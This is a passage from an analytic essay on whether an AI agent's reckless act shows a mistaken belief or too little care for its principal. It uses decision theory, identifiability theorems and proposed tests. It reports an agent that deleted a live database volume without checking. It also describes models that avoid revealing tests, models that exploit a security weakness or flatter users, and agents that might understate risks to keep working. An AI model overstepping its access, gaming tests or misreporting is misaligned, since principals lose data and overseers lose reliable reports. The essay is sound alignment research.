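Xu and colleagues use a related model to explain why an AI might keep agreeing with users who are wrong. The AI falsely assumes that users reward either agreement or correction, so the approval rates for the two add up to 100%. Suppose that agreement actually earns approval 60% of the time and correction 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees its 60% success rate, infers that correction would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. If it had started by correcting people, it would have seen a 90% success rate and kept correcting them. The agreeing agent's data are accurate, but it never observes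 how often correction earns approval. Similarly, an agent that never asks permission may never learn how little its principal minds being asked.

All this holds for any agent that satisfies the assumptions, but it is much less clear that language models do. Xu and colleagues claim more on this point than their experiments show. They had six language models choose repeatedly between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it. An exploit earned 100 points if it went undetected and lost 100 if it was detected, while a report always earned 10, so the critical level for the risk of detection was 45%. To make a model overconfident, they instructed it to put that risk below 10% and to "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The models went on exploiting the weakness nearly all the time, even when detection was certain. Since the models had been given the false belief and told to keep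 it, the result mostly shows that they followed instructions.

In the opposite condition, the pessimistic agent was told that the risk was above 90%, but also that safety was its highest priority. This changed its values along with its beliefs, so the beliefs alone may not explain its caution.

A separate experiment on agreement and correction is more informative, because it did not dictate a false belief. The models had to maximize a "user satisfaction score" and could see their last ten results. As the theory predicts, they reliably corrected users when correction usually earned approval and agreement usually didn't. When both usually earned approval, the outcome varied from run to run, and when neither did, the models kept switching. However, the much simpler habit of repeating whatever just worked and switching after a failure would produce roughly the same pattern, so the experiment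 doesn't establish that the models hold the theory's particular false assumption.

Even if a deployed agent were in such a trap, it would be odd to say that it wasn't trying to help. Xu and colleagues use the phrase "rational misalignment", but the risk-taking agent in their model is right about the payoffs and wrong only about the probability. If those payoffs include the principal's whole loss, w is 1. Even a belief that nothing can change differs from a goal here, because the belief concerns one particular hazard and the agent might be careful about every other, whereas an agent that gives its principal too little weight will be careless about all of them. Defenders of the intent view can still call the trapped agent mistaken, but they can't assume that such mistakes go away with experience.

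As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose restricting what an agent can believe, for instance by adding a risk-assessing component whose estimates cannot fall below some minimum. In the example, any minimum above 0.05% would stop an agent with the right weight and stakes from deleting the volume. A higher minimum could restrain even an agent that gives its principal too little weight. With a weight of 0.02 and a minimum risk of 3%, such an agent counts the expected loss as 0.02 × 0.03 × $100,000 = $60 and declines. But with the same minimum, an agent whose weight is 1 would refuse every deletion worth less than $3,000 when the loss at stake is $100,000, even if the true risk were negligible. Developers would be offsetting one error with another, and some of the principal's work would be left undone.

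### What a skipped check implies

The PocketOS agent didn't look up what its command would do or ask anyone. Some people would take this as the real sign that it didn't care. We tend to blame a person who throws away somebody else's papers without looking more than one who looks and misreads them. The agent also chooses whether to look, so not looking might show how much weight it gives to harm even if the deletion doesn't. Christiano could accept this argument, since he expects an aligned agent to try to find out what its principal wants.

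Suppose that the agent with the $50 benefit could spend $5 to find out for certain whether the volume holds live data. If it does, the agent leaves the volume alone, and if it doesn't, the agent deletes it and gains the $50. Checking first is therefore worth (1 − p) × b − $5 to the agent, and deleting at once is worth b − w × p × L. Checking is the better of the two when

p × (w × L − b) > $5

With the correct values, the left-hand side is 0.02 × ($100,000 − $50) = $1,999, so the agent should certainly check. The next table shows what the agents whose values are 50 times too low would do.

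| The agent's values | Delete at once | Check first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | $50 − $2,000 = −$1,950 | 0.98 × $50 − $5 = $44 | checks |
| Probability 50 times too low | $50 − $40 = $10 | 0.9996 × $50 − $5 = $44.98 | checks |
| Stakes 50 times too low | $50 − $40 = $10 | 0.98 × $50 − $5 = $44 | checks |
| Weight 50 times too low | $50 − $40 = $10 | 0.98 × $50 − $5 = $44 | checks |

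When a $5 check is available, none of these agents deletes the volume at once, not even the one whose weight is too low. The agent whose three values are each 4 times too low would also check, because its left-hand side is $31.

An agent has to be much further off to skip the check. If only its probability is wrong, it must be about 400 times too low, or 0.005% instead of 2%. If only the stakes or only the weight is wrong, it must be about 333 times too low, which means a loss of $300 instead of $100,000 or a weight of 0.003 instead of 1. An agent would also delete the volume without looking if all three values were each 7.5 times too low. As a rough rule, the errors multiplied together must be as large as the true expected loss divided by the cost of the check, which here is $2,000 / $5 = 400. In the photographs case, the expected loss was $250 and asking cost $5, so an error of 50 times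 was enough to keep those agents from asking.

An agent that skips an easy check when a great deal is at stake has probably either got a number grossly wrong or never considered the risk. But the skipped check doesn't show which number is wrong. An agent that puts the probability of harm at 0.005% has no reason to check, and neither does an agent that gives the harm a weight of 0.003.

The formula leaves out some innocent explanations. The agent may overestimate what the check costs. If it thinks checking would cost its principal $40 instead of $5, a 50-fold error in any of the three values is enough to make it delete without checking. Training could have this effect, and Greenblatt speculates that a penalty for long answers may have taught the models he used to finish early. The agent may also doubt that checking would help. If it expects a check to catch live data only one time in ten,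 the left-hand side of the formula shrinks to a tenth. Finally, no agent can check everything. Spending $5 to check each of 200 commands in a task would cost its principal $1,000, so the agent needs some habit for deciding what to check, and even a habit that works well overall will sometimes miss a command that needed checking.

An agent that avoids a check because the check might reveal a problem is a different case. Greenblatt suspects that the models he used were reluctant to run tests that might expose flaws in their work, though he is less confident of this than of his other observations. They tested whole programs surprisingly little, even when he asked them to, and preferred narrow tests that they could expect to pass. He guesses that they had learned to associate failed tests with low scores.

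The formula gives no reason for that kind of avoidance. If a check is free, an agent never loses by looking, and one with any doubt about the volume gains by it, unless w × L is below b and it would delete live data anyway. An agent that turns down a free check to escape bad news is treating the news itself as something bad, which is hard to describe as a mistake about the volume. Real tests are not free, though, and they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Greenblatt thinks poor judgment about how to test software is probably part of the explanation. The public evidence in the PocketOS case shows that the agent did not check, but not that it was trying to escape bad news.

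## The view that behavior cannot separate the three

An agent that deletes a storage volume to gain $50 shows that its w × p × L is below $50, but not how that product divides into weight, probability and stakes. Economists and computer scientists have proved several results suggesting that watching the agent for longer, or in more varied situations, would not reveal this either. How strongly the results support that conclusion depends on what an observer may assume about the agent.

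### What the switching point reveals

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers an agent the same risky deletion, wiping its memory each time and gradually raising the benefit. The benefit at which the agent changes from declining to deleting is its switching point. It is $2,000 for the agent with the correct values, and $40 for an agent with any one of the three values 50 times too low. An experimenter who finds a switching point of $40 knows the product of the three values exactly but can't tell which value is too low. The product is identifiable, meaning that the available observations could in principle determine it uniquely, but its three factors are not.

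Adding more hazards doesn't help by itself. With ten hazards and the same weight throughout, the experimenter gets ten switching points but has 21 unknowns (ten probabilities, ten stakes and the weight). Suppose all ten switching points are 50 times too low. A single wrong weight would produce this behavior, but so would general overconfidence that makes the agent underestimate all ten probabilities.

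Choices about checking reveal slightly more. By the earlier formula for skipped checks, an agent with a product of $40 would pay at most p × (w × L − b) to find out for certain whether the volume holds live data. With a benefit of $50, that maximum is $39 if the agent's weight or stakes are 50 times too low, and $39.98 if its probability is 50 times too low. An experimenter who could measure these prices to the cent could work out p, but she still couldn't separate the weight from the stakes, because w and L appear in these calculations only as w × L. The distinction matters under the intent view, which treats a wrong weight as misalignment and wrong stakes as a mistake.

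The price of the check reveals p because paying it is a kind of bet, in which the agent gives up some money and collects $50 if the volume holds only test data. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage all proposed inferring people's probabilities from their bets, and much of modern decision theory is based on this idea.

### When a dollar is not worth the same in every state

Savage's theory describes a choice in terms of states of the world, such as "the volume holds live data", and the outcome of each option in each state. If a person's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, one can describe the person as maximizing expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for that person. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that the theory yields exactly one probability for each state only if one assumes that an outcome has the same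 utility in every state.

The assumption often fails for people. Money, for instance, may be worth more or less to somebody who is seriously ill. If we drop the assumption, we can multiply a state's probability by any factor, divide all utilities in that state by the same factor, and leave every choice unchanged. The probabilities must still add up to 100%, so the other state's probability changes too, and its utilities change to compensate.

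The next table applies this to the volume. The mistaken agent puts the chance of live data at 0.04% instead of 2% and counts every dollar in full. The indifferent agent correctly puts the chance at 2%. But if the volume holds live data, it counts every dollar gained or lost as two cents. If the volume doesn't, it counts each dollar as $1.02, which is the compensating change. Deleting live data loses a net $99,950.

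| Option | Value to the mistaken agent | Value to the indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.0004 × (−$99,950) + 0.9996 × $50 = $10 | 0.02 × (−$1,999) + 0.98 × $51 = $10 |
| Check first for $5 | 0.0004 × (−$5) + 0.9996 × $45 = $44.98 | 0.02 × (−$0.10) + 0.98 × $45.90 = $44.98 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

The two agents would also agree about any other option. Both would pay up to $39.98 for the check, so measuring that price no longer distinguishes them. Yet one of them is badly informed, and the other hardly cares what happens if there is live data on the volume.

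This indifferent agent discounts everything in that state, including its own losses, whereas the earlier agent with a weight of 0.02 discounted its principal's loss but counted the loss from the check in full. An agent might behave like this if it expected to fail the task anyway whenever live data was involved, so that little else mattered. More bets can't rule out this indifference, because every bet pays off in one state or the other, and how much a payoff matters there is what is in doubt. Savage's conditions don't rule it out either. They roughly require an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, which both agents do.

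Baccelli retells an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), in which the probability inferred from a person's choices depends on the currency used to describe the prizes. In a version with dollars and euros, a dollar will be worth one euro if some event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. A person is indifferent between winning $100 if the event happens and winning $100 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think the event has a probability of one half. But in euros, the prizes are €100 if the event happens and €50 if it doesn't. If it is a euro that is worth the same to her either way, she must think the probability is one third. Her choices are the same under both descriptions, so they don't show which currency to treat as stable.

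Economists have tried to restore a unique probability by collecting other kinds of data. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) also uses the preferences a person would have if the states had some hypothetical probabilities, and requires her actual preferences to be consistent with these. For example, one would ask what she would choose if the chance of live data were 10%. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this method doesn't guarantee a unique probability, because the result depends on which hypothetical probabilities one picks. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that decide both the state and the prize. It obtains a unique probability, at least relative to a certain set of states.

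All of this requires more than watching what somebody does in the situations she actually faces. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent would be a test that tells it the odds and assumes that it believes them. An agent's attempts to make an event more or less likely are another possible source of evidence, since they can show how much it minds the event. Many decision theorists think choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has some influence over how likely events are. Baccelli disagrees and argues that some alternatives to expected utility are less vulnerable to the problem, but he warns against treating this as encouraging for the behavioral approach.

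Attitude to risk adds a further unknown. Suppose an agent has the probability and the size of the loss right, but counts each dollar its principal loses after the first for slightly less than the one before. If it raises the loss to the power 0.66, it treats $100,000 as about $2,000 and has a switching point of about $40. It would look careful with small sums and reckless with large ones. Whether that is misalignment depends on where the attitude comes from. The agent may wrongly believe that its principal likes to gamble, or it may know that she is cautious and gamble anyway. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that most work on inferring an agent's aims from its actions, known as inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the agent is neutral about risk, although people often aren't.

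### Perfect planners and perfectly wrong ones

So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses whatever looks best to it. If the observer can't assume that, the ambiguity becomes almost total. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, using three concepts. A policy is a complete description of what an agent does in every situation. A reward function scores each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A planner turns the reward function into the policy, and includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs.

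They write about human preferences, but the mathematics applies equally to software. The weight an agent gives its principal's loss belongs to the reward function, and an error about the probability of harm belongs to the planner. An error about the stakes could belong to either, for the same reason that the deleted photographs were hard to classify. Deciding whether an agent was mistaken or uncaring therefore requires splitting its policy into a planner and a reward function.

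Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. So without some assumption about the planner, behavior doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what the agent wants.

They also construct specific ways to split behavior into a planner and a reward, which can be applied to an agent that deletes a volume. The agent might be a perfect planner that is rewarded for exactly what it does, in which case it wanted to delete the volume and succeeded. It might be a perfectly wrong planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward, and be rewarded for leaving the volume alone. Or it might have no preferences and run the command as a reflex. More generally, for any planner with a reward function R, one can construct an opposite planner that behaves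 the same way with the reward function −R.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. New environments don't necessarily help either, since the perfect planner with R and the perfectly wrong planner with −R still choose the same action there, as the two reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with a more familiar ambiguity, in which several reward functions lead a perfectly rational agent to the same behavior. Watching the agent in enough environments can resolve much of that ambiguity, but only because the observer knows that the agent is rational.

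Preferring simple explanations does not rule out an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants, even though such an agent seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that reproduces the policy must contain the information in the policy. The reflex agent needs hardly anything more, so it is among the simplest explanations. Negating a planner and its reward function takes a couple of minus signs, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original.

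This result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complicated than the strange ones, because it would have to specify how strong every bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem with R and −R doesn't depend on this conjecture.

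Nobody seriously thinks the PocketOS agent wanted to keep the database safe and always chose the worst way to do it, but our reason for dismissing the idea comes from a background assumption about agents, not from anything this agent did. Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the explanations that people do take seriously either. "The probability was 50 times too low" and "the weight was 50 times too low" each change one number by the same factor. Favoring simplicity would also count against an explanation with three errors, each by a factor of 4, even though that explanation may well be right.

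### What one has to assume

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, in models of how people make a series of decisions under uncertainty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this research alongside the machine-learning work. In the models it discusses, a person has rewards for actions in different situations, beliefs about which situation each action will lead to, and a discount factor for how much the future counts. The survey compares how many numbers are needed to describe all this with how many the person's behavior provides. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, the full description needs 321 numbers, most of them for beliefs, and behavior provides 20.

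The missing numbers have to come from another source. If researchers already know the rewards, they may be able to recover the beliefs, as one group did for professional tennis players choosing where to serve. More often, researchers assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. They can then estimate the beliefs from how often things happen and infer the rewards. Even then, they have to know the reward of at least one action in every situation, or assume some simple formula for the rewards. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behavior perfectly and still get the other rewards wrong.

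For a reckless agent, the assumption would almost entirely determine the verdict. The agent whose only fault is that it puts the probability of harm 50 times too low has a switching point of $40. An observer who assumes that the agent has rational expectations and the correct stakes will divide $40 by $2,000, get a weight of 0.02, and call the agent misaligned. An agent whose only fault is a weight of 0.02 also switches at $40. An observer who assumes that agents always care properly, and that this one has the stakes right, will work out a probability of 0.04% and call the agent mistaken. Both observers are wrong about the agent, even though their explanations fit the switching point exactly.

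Rawat and Rust also cite a more encouraging result in their survey. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof applies to agents whose planning method the observer knows. When the planning method is also unknown, a second environment may not help.

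Rawat and Rust also note that an observer can sometimes predict an agent's behavior without working out everything behind it. In the volume example, an observer who knows only that w × p × L is $40 can predict that the agent will delete the volume to gain $50 but not to gain $30. The observer can't predict from the product alone what the agent will do once somebody tells it the correct figures, or how it will behave with access to a new system, where its beliefs may be better or worse but its weight would presumably be the same. People want to know whether an agent was mistaken or uncaring so that they can make those predictions.

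In practice, any assumption about how an agent turns its aims into actions will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate call this misspecification and think it is impossible to eliminate, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so they focus on how much damage a small error does. For several standard models of behavior, they derive exact conditions on how far an agent may depart from the model before the inferred rewards become unreliable. In the example with the volume, the damage is proportionate, since an observer who overestimates the agent's p by 10% underestimates its w by about 9%. But Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that an error about which options the agent has can be catastrophic for the inference. For instance, someone who believes that an agent could have asked its principal will take its silence for indifference, when the agent may not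 have known that it could ask.

### An experiment with role-playing agents

The theorems don't establish how hard the inference is in practice when an observer has some help. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) tested this with agents whose profiles they had assigned. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, played characters exploring a dungeon described in text. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", which makes 36 profiles.

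The "belief systems" are the moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. Despite their name, they have nothing to do with probabilities, and they are closer to the weight an agent gives to others' interests than to its estimates of p or L. The study compares what an agent is after with how it regards other people and rules while pursuing it. Both are kinds of values, so the study can't show that beliefs about harm are harder to infer than values.

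The characters faced moral dilemmas and objects they could take or leave. A heavy golden idol, for example, suits a character who wants wealth but slows one who wants speed. Starace and Soule kept only episodes in which a character had acted consistently with its profile, which left about 10,000 episodes and 1.2 million steps. They trained neural networks on most of these episodes and tested whether the networks could identify the characters' profiles in the rest.

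The networks identified the motivation correctly 98% to 100% of the time. For the moral outlook, the best network was right 34% of the time and an older type of network 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to recognize, at 59%, and lawful neutral ones the hardest, at 23%. Starace and Soule explain that betrayal and exploitation are distinctive, whereas a character may help someone out of kindness, out of respect for the rules or in the hope of a favor. They also redesigned the dungeon so that dilemmas filled 81% of its rooms instead of 30%, and let the network see questions the characters had asked. These changes raised the older network's accuracy only from 19% to 23%.

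This fits the view that an agent's behavior reveals its immediate goal more readily than its regard for others, but the evidence is fairly weak. A classifier can't recover a difference that the role-playing never produced. In one example Starace and Soule print, a chaotic evil character is offered power over helpless prisoners and reports the abuse to the authorities. Their scoring gives this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. They suspect that the model's safety training often made its villains behave better than intended. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the behavior lacks the information or their networks failed to find it.

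The near-perfect results for motivation show how much an observer can infer with a suitable assumption. The networks learned from thousands of labeled episodes how this particular model plays a wealth-seeking character, knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. When Starace and Soule applied the same networks, without retraining, to characters played by three other language models, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for motivation and between 11% and 22% for moral outlook. Classifiers trained on those other models may be just as accurate as the originals. But a company that learned to recognize carelessness in one model's behavior shouldn't expect the method to work unchanged on the next model.

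### Reasonable assumptions

We see what other people do and never their reward functions, yet we constantly judge whether somebody was careless or misinformed, and we often agree. Courts do the same when they decide whether a defendant consciously disregarded a risk. Taken literally, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that people couldn't understand each other in this way either. Armstrong and Mindermann sensibly conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't establish them, and they hope that a few simple ones would be enough to infer the rest from data.

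The theorems therefore rule out only inference without assumptions, which nobody needs to attempt. The more serious worry is that the assumptions we use for people may not be reasonable for AI agents. If a human engineer knew how to find an access token and write a deletion request, we would assume that she also knew the difference between a test system and a live one, and we would blame her accordingly. Abdelwahab complains that coding agents often have the first kind of knowledge without the second. An observer who judges an agent as if it were that engineer will tend to mistake its ignorance for indifference.

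Even so, the assumptions needn't be exact to be useful. Suppose an agent deletes the volume to gain $50 when the true probability of harm is 2% and the true loss is $100,000. Suppose also that we know the agent well enough to be confident that it underestimated neither the probability nor the loss by more than a factor of 4. Its p × L is then at least 0.005 × $25,000 = $125. Since it deleted the volume, w × p × L was below $50, so its weight w must have been below 0.4. This is enough to conclude that the agent cared too little, even though we don't know the exact weight.

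That conclusion no longer follows if we know less about the agent's estimates. If its estimates of the probability and the stakes could each be 10 times too low, p × L might be as little as $20, and the deletion would show only that the weight was below 2.5. An agent with the correct weight of 1 could have done the same. In the PocketOS case, outsiders can't tell, even to within a factor of ten, how likely the agent thought the damage was or how large a loss it expected, so the deletion alone doesn't show that its weight was too low.

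## The view that well-chosen tests can separate them

Nobody can rerun the deletion at PocketOS with one detail changed, but an experimenter with a copy of the same model can build a simulated system, present it as often as she likes, and decide each time what to tell the agent about the danger. If she states the probability of harm, p, and the size of the loss, L, and the agent believes her, only a low weight on that loss, w, can still make it reckless. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because she still has to assume that the agent compares the benefit with something like w × p × L, but she no longer has to guess what the agent believes about p and L.

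### Stating two quantities to measure the third

The following procedure is hypothetical and uses the earlier invented figures. The experimenter sets up a simulated hosting account in which 2% of the volumes hold live data. She gives the volumes realistic names and files, so that an attentive agent could estimate that figure. Losing live data would cost the principal $100,000. At every stage, she tests many different benefits for the deletion, each on a fresh copy of the agent, to find the switching point.

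In stage one, she tells the agent both figures. The switching point is then w × 0.02 × $100,000, or w × $2,000, so dividing it by $2,000 gives the weight w.

In stage two, she states the loss but withholds the probability, so the agent has to judge from the names and files how likely live data is. The switching point is now w × p × $100,000. She already knows w, so she can work out p.

In stage three, she states the 2% probability but withholds the size of the loss. The agent's switching point is then w × 0.02 × L, so given w, she can solve for L, the agent's estimate of the loss.

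| The agent's values | Stage one: both stated | Stage two: probability withheld | Stage three: loss withheld | What she infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | w = 1, p = 2%, L = $100,000 |
| Probability 50 times too low | $2,000 | $40 | $2,000 | w = 1, p = 0.04%, L = $100,000 |
| Stakes 50 times too low | $2,000 | $2,000 | $40 | w = 1, p = 2%, L = $2,000 |
| Weight 50 times too low | $40 | $40 | $40 | w = 0.02, p = 2%, L = $100,000 |
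| Each of the three 4 times too low | $500 | $125 | $125 | w = 0.25, p = 0.5%, L = $25,000 |

The procedure separates the three agents that each have a single error. They would all switch at $40 if she stated neither figure. The agent with the wrong probability is suitably careful when told the odds, and reckless only when it has to estimate them. The agent with the wrong weight switches at $40 whichever figures she states, because it already had both right. Stating the odds also separates the two agents whose bets all agreed. The mistaken one moves to $2,000, and the one to whom a dollar meant little if there was live data stays at $40.

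A further measurement can test the decision rule. If the experimenter tells the agent in the bottom row neither figure, the rule implies that it should switch at $125 × $125 / $500 = $31.25. If it switches at $300 instead, it isn't combining the three quantities in the assumed way, and the inferred values mean little.

The measurements will also be noisy, since a language model may choose differently when it is given the same offer twice. If each switching point could be 20% too high or too low, the inferred p could be 50% too high. Measurements this imprecise can't distinguish a weight of 0.9 from a weight of 1, but they can still reveal an error by a factor of 50.

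Testing for wrong stakes takes extra care, because L depends partly on how much the principal would mind the loss. In the case of the deleted photographs, the experimenter could tell the agent that the folder holds the only copies without saying how the woman feels about them. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in that run, but keeps it in another after being told that she would be distraught. We could conclude that it gives her distress some weight, but not whether it had misjudged her feelings in the first run or had never considered them.

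### Two simpler tests

Developers will often want a quicker test. They can take a situation in which the agent acted recklessly, give the agent the true facts, and see whether it stops. An agent that believes the expected loss is $2,000 and still deletes the volume to gain $50 must give that loss a weight below 50 / 2,000, or 0.025.

If the agent stops, the experimenter learns much less, because even an agent with a weight of 0.03 would stop, and that agent would accept $33 of expected loss for each dollar of benefit. She can make the test stricter by raising the benefit. At $1,900, only an agent with a weight of at least 0.95 stops.

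Stopping also doesn't show which fact the agent lacked. The agent whose three errors are each by a factor of 4 stops whether she tells it only the probability or only the loss, because either fact raises its product from $31.25 to $125. If she tried one fact and saw the agent stop, she might wrongly conclude that she had found the whole cause.

The agent may also take the facts as a hint, because people who mention a danger usually want it avoided. To check for this, the experimenter can also supply reassuring facts. If she says the chance of live data is only 0.01%, the expected loss is $10, and an agent that stands to gain $50 should delete the volume. An agent that still declines may be reacting to the mention of danger rather than to the figure.

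Another test keeps p and L fixed and changes whether the loss falls on the principal or the task. The weight is how much the agent counts the principal's loss relative to benefit from the task, so the test compares a $100,000 loss to the principal with a setback that destroys $100,000 worth of the task's results. An agent whose only error is a probability 50 times too low switches at $40 in both versions. An agent whose weight is 0.02 switches at $40 when the loss falls on the principal and at $2,000 when it falls on the task, and the ratio of the first figure to the second is the weight.

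This works even if the experimenter doesn't know what probability the agent has in mind, because the same p appears in both switching points and cancels out. Decision analysts have used a related approach for people. *Eliciting von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities when probabilities are distorted or unknown* (1996) presents a way to measure how much someone values different outcomes without knowing the probabilities, though it requires a few more questions and somewhat more complicated lotteries.

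The comparison works only if nothing else changes. If the experimenter moves the loss from a hobbyist to a hospital, the agent may reasonably expect better backups, which changes p or L. She should also state the size of the loss in both versions, because an agent may underestimate losses to its principal but not losses to its task. If she compares a loss to the principal with a loss to a stranger, a difference in the agent's behavior is harder to interpret, because on the intent view a stranger's loss matters only as much as the principal minds it.

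### Asking for a probability

If we ask the agent how likely it thinks the harm is, its answer may reflect more than the probability it assigns. Statisticians have long known that an expert's answer to such a question can depend on what she stands to gain or lose. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler examine three ways of eliciting a probability in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988).

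In the lottery method, the expert chooses between a prize she gets if the event happens and a known chance of winning the same prize. The experimenter varies that chance until she is indifferent between the two. A scoring rule pays her according to how well her stated probability matches what happens. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the price she puts on it reveals her probability.

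If every extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, all three methods yield her true probability. If not, the lottery still does, provided that she has no other stake in the event, which Kadane and Winkler call the no-stakes condition. The other two methods need both this condition and payoffs close to zero. When the expert does have another stake and the value of an extra dollar varies, all three methods can give the wrong probability.

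The error can be large. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that a volume holds live data. If it did, she would lose her job, and a dollar would then be worth ten times as much to her. This makes a prize that pays out in that event unusually attractive to her, so the lottery method would put her probability at (0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98), or about 17%.

An expert's attitude to risk can also distort the probabilities she reports. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites work by Winkler and Murphy on a common scoring rule, under which risk-averse experts report probabilities that are too close to equal and risk-seeking experts report probabilities that are too extreme. An expert who believes a risk is 2% might therefore report a higher figure if she is risk-averse, or a lower one if she is risk-seeking.

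An AI agent in the middle of a task may also have a reason to understate a risk when asked about it, because reporting a high risk could prevent it from finishing. The experimenter can avoid this by asking a fresh copy of the agent with no task to complete. However, the fresh copy's estimate may differ from the one the working agent acts on, especially if that agent tends to adopt whatever belief lets it continue.

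### What inconsistent choices reveal

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) shows what researchers can still learn when they have only records of past decisions and can't tell the decision maker anything. It studies judges in New York City who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. If a judge releases many people who then fail to appear, she may be underestimating the risk (a wrong p), or she may mind missed court dates less than she minds locking people up (a different w).

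Rambachan proves in a 2022 draft of the paper that the records can't distinguish them if every characteristic of a defendant may affect what the judge values. He therefore assumes that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, affect only her estimate of the risk, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Other characteristics, such as race or age, may also affect how lenient she wants to be, so he compares only defendants who are alike in these respects.

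Among such defendants, a judge with accurate beliefs should release those whose risk is below some threshold and detain the rest. Suppose the people she releases from one group fail to appear more often than the people she detains from another group would have. No threshold could explain this, so her estimates of risk must be wrong.

Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released. But the city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the people whom more lenient judges release show roughly how similar defendants behave. This puts an upper limit on how often the detained defendants would have failed to appear in court.

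The draft uses 569,256 cases from 2008 to 2013 and tests the 25 judges who heard the most, each with at least 5,000 cases. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk. In the draft's hypothetical example, such a judge treats defendants with risks of 80% and 20% as if the risks were 67% and 33%. The finding depends on the exclusion restriction, since a judge who wanted to punish people for missing court in the past could look mistaken when she wasn't. Rambachan therefore repeated the test under several assumptions about which characteristics affect a judge's values.

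The same reasoning applies to an agent that deletes storage volumes. Suppose every deletion brings the same benefit and every loss of live data costs the same principal $100,000. The agent deletes volumes with "old" in their names, 5% of which hold live data, but spares volumes labeled "archive", only 1% of which do. No single weight on the principal's losses explains this pattern, so the agent must be misjudging at least one of the probabilities. The experimenter has to assume that a volume's name affects only the agent's beliefs, which seems safer than the corresponding assumption about judges. She also doesn't have to tell the agent anything, so the test doesn't depend on whether the agent believes her.

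But the method misses errors that are the same everywhere, because an agent that underestimates every probability by a factor of 50 still ranks the volumes correctly. Rambachan's estimates have the same limit. They show how a judge's beliefs about one group compare with her beliefs about another, but not whether all her beliefs are too low.

### When the observer knows the goal

The goal of a professional tennis player is hardly in doubt. Klaassen and Magnus, who studied serving at Wimbledon in *The efficiency of top agents* (2009), think it reasonable to assume that players want to maximize their chance of winning. An observer who accepts this can look for the beliefs that would make a player's choices sensible.

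Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this for the direction of serves. From records of professional matches, they estimated how often serves to the left, to the right and at the opponent's body went in and won the point. They calculated that with better choices Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, if Djokovic didn't adapt. They then estimated the beliefs under which the players' serves would have been close to optimal. Because these beliefs differed from the true chances, the researchers attribute the players' losses mainly to wrong beliefs and not to poor choices given those beliefs.

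Their claim that players could gain so much by serving differently is contested. Anderson and colleagues note that a study of nearly 500,000 serves supports the older finding that top players win about equally often whichever way they serve.

Even when the goal is known, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the player plans. If Nadal planned for the whole service game, his serves against Roger Federer would imply that he expected to win about 64% of those games, when he actually won 79%. Assuming that players think only about the current point usually fits the data better. An AI agent that doesn't look beyond its next step could similarly seem to believe its actions were harmless, when it had failed to plan for the consequences.

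An observer can't take an AI agent's goal for granted, but an experimenter can assign it a goal for which the principal's losses are irrelevant. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how much the experimenter could learn from this. They take the agent's goal as given and use its actions to recover a model of how the world works, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal.

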